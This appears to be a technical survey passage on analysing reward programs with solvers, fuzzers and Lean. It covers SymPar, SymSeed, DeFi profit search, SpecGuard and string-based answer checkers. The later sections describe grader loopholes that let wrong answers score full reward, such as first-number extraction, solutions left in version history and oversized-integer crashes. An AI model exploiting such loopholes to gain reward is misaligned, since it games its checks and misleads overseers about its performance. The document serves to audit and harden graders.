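To give learning algorithms finitely many states to work with, Ghaffari and colleagues divide up a simulator's states by path condition. Their tool, SymPar, does this in three steps:

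1. For each action, SymPar runs the step function and the reward function with a symbolic state and that action fixed, and collects the path conditions.
2. It combines the path conditions for different actions and keeps the combinations that Z3 finds satisfiable. Each one is a part. For any given action, all states in a part follow the same path.
3. If symbolic execution stopped early, it puts all states that no path condition covers into one extra part.

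In the mouse example, the room is 10 by 10, the cheese is at (10, 2) and the trap is at (10, 1). The mouse moves one unit at a time. Moving up gives five path conditions, moving down six, moving left two and moving right seven. These conditions can be combined in up to 420 ways, most of them impossible.

The same path conditions show where the reward is highest. The mouse gets the maximum reward of 0 when it reaches the cheese at (10, 2) by moving up from (10, 1), down from (10, 3) or right from (9, 2). It also gets 0 by moving right from (10, 2), because the wall keeps it there. But an episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or the trap at (10, 1), so only the moves from (10, 3) and (9, 2) can earn the maximum in an ordinary episode. A single-step analysis can't rule out the other two moves unless it includes the rule for ending episodes as a constraint.

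The number of parts depends on the branches in the code, not the size of the state space. SymPar found 33 parts for a maze, 51 for the mouse's room and 73 for Wumpus World, a grid where the agent looks for gold and avoids holes. These numbers stayed the same when Ghaffari and colleagues enlarged the grids to 1,000 by 1,000, because a test such as `x == W` creates one branch whether W is 10 or 1,000. The conditions do change, so SymPar has to run again for each grid size. For a reward program, this suggests that wide input ranges don't by themselves create more paths.

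Ghaffari and colleagues then trained agents on the parts. They compared SymPar with tile coding, which cuts the state space into equal rectangles, and with CAT-RL, which forms its groups during training. The table gives the share of training episodes that succeeded:

| Problem | Parts (SymPar) | Success | Tiles | Success | Groups (CAT-RL) | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple maze | 33 | 74.9% | 10,000 | 6.0% | 154 | 63.0% |
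| Two agents in a grid | 130 | 5.8% | 10,000 | 0.0% | 620 | 0.0% |
| Wumpus World, 64 × 64 | 73 | 18.4% | 4,096 | 9.6% | 157 | 2.7% |
| Wumpus World, 16 × 16 | 52 | 37.3% | 64 | 19.1% | 22 | 14.5% |
| Mouse in a room | 51 | 13.2% | 64 | 0.0% | 100 | 1.7% |
| Braking car | 81 | 89.1% | 81 | 82.0% | 127 | 34.0% |
| Mountain car | 70 | 82.2% | 81 | 59.4% | 16 | 78.7% |
| Random walk | 184 | 61.2% | 196 | 6.5% | 52 | 41.8% |

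SymPar has the highest success rate on all eight problems. The comparison with tile coding is fairest in the last five rows, where the numbers of parts and tiles are similar. In those rows, SymPar's success rate is 7 to 55 percentage points higher. In the first three rows, tile coding has one tile for every state. Ghaffari and colleagues count the larger number of tiles as an advantage for tile coding, but the agent has to learn about each tile separately, so having more tiles may well be a handicap.

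States on the same path also led to similar total rewards over whole episodes. For three of the problems, the researchers picked five parts at random and started episodes from five states in each. The total reward varied by at most 0.3% within a part. In these problems, at least, the branches taken in a single step also provide some information about long-term reward.

SymPar fails on cart pole, the problem of balancing a pole on a cart. One continuous formula describes the motion, so the code has no interesting branches and SymPar puts all states in one part. This would matter less in a search for the maximum reward, because the solver would have only one formula to maximize, though a hard one with trigonometric functions. SymPar uses dReal for such functions.

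Code with too many branches causes the opposite problem. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branch points, and combining the path conditions of several actions multiplies the work. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest limiting the depth of the search, which gives fewer and larger parts. This only reduces performance somewhat in training, but it leaves states without an upper bound when the goal is to find a maximum. The parts also depend on how the simulator is written, so two programs that behave identically can give different results.

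### Starting episodes from witnesses

A follow-up tool, SymSeed, uses the solver's witnesses as starting points for training. Each witness consists of a state and an action. SymSeed takes one witness per path and drops the action, because an episode starts from a state alone. Solving for many witnesses on the same path would be slow, so SymSeed adds a little random noise to the state to get more starting points. These nearby states are probably on the same path, but SymSeed does not check this.

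One of the mouse's paths, for example, has the witness "at (9, 2), moving right". SymSeed starts an episode at (9, 2) but leaves the agent to discover that moving right leads to the cheese. If rewards are rare, starting next to one lets the agent find it early in training.

In *Symbolic State Seeding Improves Coverage Of Reinforcement Learning*, Ghaffari, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested SymSeed with seven learning algorithms. In all their test cases, starting from a mix of SymSeed's states and uniformly random ones led to faster learning and higher success rates than starting from random states alone.

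The evidence that SymSeed helps is better than the evidence for why it helps. Ghaffari (2025), in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, found that raising the share of SymSeed's states had no consistent effect. The thesis also concludes that agents need to visit fewer new states with SymSeed, but its own counts don't support this. On a problem where a car has to climb two steep slopes, an agent with random starts visited 159,028 new states. With SymSeed, the number was higher for five of the ten mixtures and lower for the other five. One comparison, on a problem with rare rewards, shows only one training run.

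SymSeed accepts any witness on a path, whatever its reward. With a small change, it could use the highest-scoring witness instead, which would let researchers test a suspected flaw directly. For the original gripper program, they could start some episodes with the cube already in the air and the gripper five centimetres away, and see whether the agent learns to stay in that state.

### Profit as the reward

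In decentralized finance, blockchain programs exchange and lend currencies. A trader's profit from a sequence of transactions is the output of these programs, so finding the most profitable sequence is similar to finding the highest total reward. *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2021) presents such a search, called DeFiPoser-SMT. Its model has 25 assets and 96 actions, such as exchanging one currency for another. The objective is to maximize the trader's final balance in a base currency while leaving all other balances unchanged.

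A witness here is a sequence of actions with an amount for each. The sequence starts from the current state of the blockchain, so its final state is reachable in the model. A witness for a single step doesn't guarantee that the state it ends in is reachable.

The arithmetic is nonlinear even without branches. Many exchanges hold a stock of two currencies and set the price so that the product of the two stocks stays constant. Suppose one exchange holds 100 units each of A and B, and another holds 121 units of A and 100 of B. A trader spends a units of A on the first exchange and gets 100a/(100 + a) units of B. Selling these on the second exchange gives a profit of

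r(a) = 121a/(100 + 2a) − a

The maximum is 0.5, at a = 5. A larger trade moves both prices against the trader, and the profit is negative above 10.5 units.

DeFiPoser-SMT uses Z3 to check whether a sequence can reach a target profit. It first tries multiples of ten to find a rough range, then bisects that range, without using an optimizing solver. For the formula above, a target of 0.4 is satisfiable but 0.6 is not.

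The number of sequences is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, so Zhou and colleagues used a few rules to prune the sequences before calling Z3. A sequence must start by spending the base currency and end by receiving it. Later actions must depend on earlier ones, and a sequence may not immediately reverse a trade, split into branches or loop.

| Actions in the sequence | All sequences | After pruning |
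| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 9,100 | 2 |
| 3 | about 857,000 | 90 |
| 4 | about 80 million | 466 |
| 5 | about 7.3 billion | 42 |

The rules leave 600 of 7.4 billion sequences. For each of these, Z3 can prove that no choice of amounts reaches a higher target in the model. But the rules are heuristics and may remove the most profitable sequence, so the best profit found is only a lower bound on the maximum over all sequences. Zhou and colleagues see no way to measure the loss because a full search is infeasible.

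The search averaged 5.39 seconds per block on a 64-core processor, which was fast enough to keep up with new blocks of transactions appearing about every 13.5 seconds. The tool saved time by rerunning Z3 only for sequences whose contracts had changed since the previous block. A reward analysis could do the same by rerunning only the queries that an edit to the program affects.

Over 150 days of past data, Z3 reported profits of 3,577 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Zhou and colleagues executed the sequences on a copy of the blockchain and confirmed only 1,552 ether, or 43% (the paper gives 40%). They ran this check because the contracts do their arithmetic with scaled integers, which the model only approximates.

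Zhou and colleagues also tried a local search, which raises the amount until the profit stops growing. It was faster than Z3 for simple cycles of trades, but it can't prove that no better amount exists. On r(a) it would stop near the best amount because the curve has a single peak, but on a curve with several peaks it could stop at a lower one.

Even so, the local-search tool earned more in total, 4,103 ether, because it could carry out several profitable sequences per block, while DeFiPoser-SMT chose only the best one. The local-search tool picked sequences greedily, which sometimes led to a smaller profit. In one block, it first took a profit of 0.11 ether, which ruled out the 0.20 ether that DeFiPoser-SMT found. The larger total shows that proving the optimum for each sequence matters less if the search leaves out combinations of sequences.

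In *More to Extract*, Chen, Tang and Duan (2026) criticize DeFiPoser for analyzing models of protocols instead of the contracts themselves. It uses constraints taken from one reference exchange for different exchanges, even if their code differs. The constraints also leave out unusual tokens, such as those with functions that can change many holders' balances at once without any trade. Chen and colleagues found such functions in 5,434 of the 22,279 token contracts they collected. Replaying witnesses can't reveal these omissions, so an upper bound proved for the model may be too low for the contracts.

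### Graders and their maximum

Many reward programs for language models are graders. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sorts them into three groups. Answer checkers extract a final answer and compare it with a reference, using string rules, numeric tolerances or symbolic algebra. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example against unit tests. In the third group, another language model judges the response.

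Finding the maximum reward of a grader is usually trivial. For example, reading the grader for Q code shows that it gives a maximum of 3.0 when all tests pass. It is more useful to check whether a wrong response can also get the maximum, but a solver can only do this if someone defines "wrong" separately from the grader.

Graders and the environments around them often have flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of its training environments, before and during a run, that led to 305 merged fixes across 114 code repositories. Some flaws were outside the reward code. For example, one public environment left the correct solution readable in the version history. A solver that analyzes only the grader's code can't find this flaw, because the grader correctly accepts the copied solution.

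### Proving that tests contradict the task

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description. If there is a contradiction, every program that passes all the tests violates the description, so only unintended programs can get the maximum reward. Their tool relies on language models and the proof assistant Lean instead of an SMT solver:

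1. A model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended result.
2. Working separately, the model translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them.
3. It then writes a connector, which turns each test's input into the form that the function expects.
4. Lean computes the function's results and checks a proof that at least one of them differs from what the tests demand.

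Suppose the description calls for sorting numbers in ascending order, but a test expects [3, 2, 1] for the input [3, 1, 2]. The Lean function returns [1, 2, 3], which shows that the test is wrong. Lean only has to calculate because the inputs and expected outputs are concrete values, whereas an SMT solver looking for a maximum has to search for an input.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in software projects, so that they contradicted the descriptions. SpecGuard detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts, with Claude Fable 5, and certified up to 51.1% with a Lean proof, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining detections rest on running the specification without a complete proof. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard compares as follows with the same model acting as a judge that reads the task and gives a verdict:

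| | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Cost per task | $0.26 | $0.84 |

SpecGuard finds slightly fewer conflicts than the judge and raises more false alarms, but it rarely clears a broken task. Where the judge gives a confident wrong answer, SpecGuard often returns "inconclusive", which is as useful here as "unknown" is from an SMT solver. Holding back the inconclusive tasks along with the flagged ones catches about 92% of the conflicts, but it also holds back about 24% of the sound tasks.

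Like proofs about reward programs, these proofs are weakest at the translation. In an audit of 60 certificates, 52 were faithful to the task, two were weak and six were spurious. All 60 came from tasks that contained a conflict, so the spurious certificates gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. Of 99 incorrect verdicts the researchers examined, 69% came from the connector, 20% from the specification and 8% from the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking.

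The certification rate depended on the kind of behaviour a test checked. Where the description specified the behaviour, SpecGuard certified 63.4% of conflicts about pure functions, whose result depends only on their inputs, and 68.5% of those about stateful code, whose result also depends on stored values. The rate for complicated algorithms was 17.8%. Of 22 conflicts that occurred naturally in software projects, SpecGuard reported nine, eight of them with certificates, and was inconclusive on 12.

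A certificate covers only contradictory tests, not weak ones. If the task is to add two numbers and the only test is that 2 and 2 give 4, the test agrees with the description, but a program that multiplies also passes. An SMT solver could help with weak tests by searching for an input, such as 1 and 2, on which a passing program differs from the specification.

### Formulas for string-based checkers

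Answer checkers work on text, so a solver needs formulas about strings. Take a checker that accepts a response if the first number in it is correct:

```python
import re

def reward(text, gold):
    m = re.search(r"\d+", text)     # first run of digits
    if m and int(m.group()) == gold:
        return 1
    return 0
```

Suppose the correct answer is 12. The query is whether a response can score 1 although its stated final answer is wrong. With "·" for joining strings, it has two parts:

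- text = p · n · s, where p contains no digit, n consists of digits and equals 12 as a number, and s does not start with a digit.
- text = q · "Final answer: " · m, where m consists of digits and does not equal 12 as a number.

The string "12 Final answer: 15" is a witness. SMT-LIB's theory of strings supports the operations this query needs, which are joining strings, matching them against regular expressions, and converting between digits and whole numbers. The conditions on p and s are necessary because a regular expression in a formula only requires that a string match, while `re.search` takes the first match and makes it as long as possible.

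Real checkers add steps that are harder to translate:

| Step in the checker | What the solver needs |
| --- | --- |
| Remove spaces and commas | A replacement that applies to every occurrence |
| Accept values within a tolerance | A conversion of decimals such as "0.50" to real numbers |
| Read a JSON object | A parser, unrolled to a fixed depth of nesting |
| Compare two algebraic expressions | A model of the algebra library, or an arbitrary true-or-false result in its place |
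| Run the response as code | A model of the programming language that covers every possible response |

The last row is infeasible in practice, which is one reason to compare specifications and tests, as SpecGuard does, instead of searching over all programs.

No algorithm can decide every formula that combines string equations, lengths and conversion to numbers. Limiting the response to, say, 200 characters leaves finitely many strings to check, but a result of "unsatisfiable" then applies only to those strings. Recent versions of Python raise an error by default when `int` receives more than 4,300 digits, so a long enough number crashes this checker, and a solver limited to 200 characters can't find that crash.

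In Python, `\d` also matches digits from other scripts, such as Arabic, and `int` converts them. SMT-LIB's string-to-integer conversion recognizes only the digits 0 to 9, so a formula that uses it directly leaves out responses that the real checker accepts.

### Fuzzing the checkers

A fuzzer can look for the same errors without formulas. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) generates responses with known mistakes, such as contradictory final answers or duplicate keys in JSON, and passes each one to both a loose checker and a strict one. A response that only the loose checker accepts plays the same role as a solver's witness.

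Ray's deliberately faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong JSON tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. These rates depend heavily on which bugs and mistakes Ray chose to include, so they don't indicate how common such errors are in practice. How quickly a search could exploit the bugs is more informative. In 94 of 100 trials with the mathematical checker, a search that used only the rewards took at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that scored, and it never took more than four. The search drew on a prepared pool of responses, which made the task easier, but finding bugs this shallow clearly doesn't require a solver.

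Ray also tested existing checkers, and one of them, math-verify, accepted ten of the 60 responses that Ray's stricter rule counts as wrong. All ten contained the correct value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether this is a bug depends on the format that the task requires. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. Stricter checking can thus reject unfamiliar formats as well as wrong answers.

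Fuzzing runs the real checker, so it avoids the translation problems with digits and first matches, and it works on code that calls an algebra library. It can't show that no errors remain, and Ray claims the strict checkers' rate of zero only for the generated cases. For an answer checker with short extraction rules, it makes sense to fuzz first and fix the errors found. A solver can then search for a response, up to a stated length, on which the loose and strict rules still disagree.
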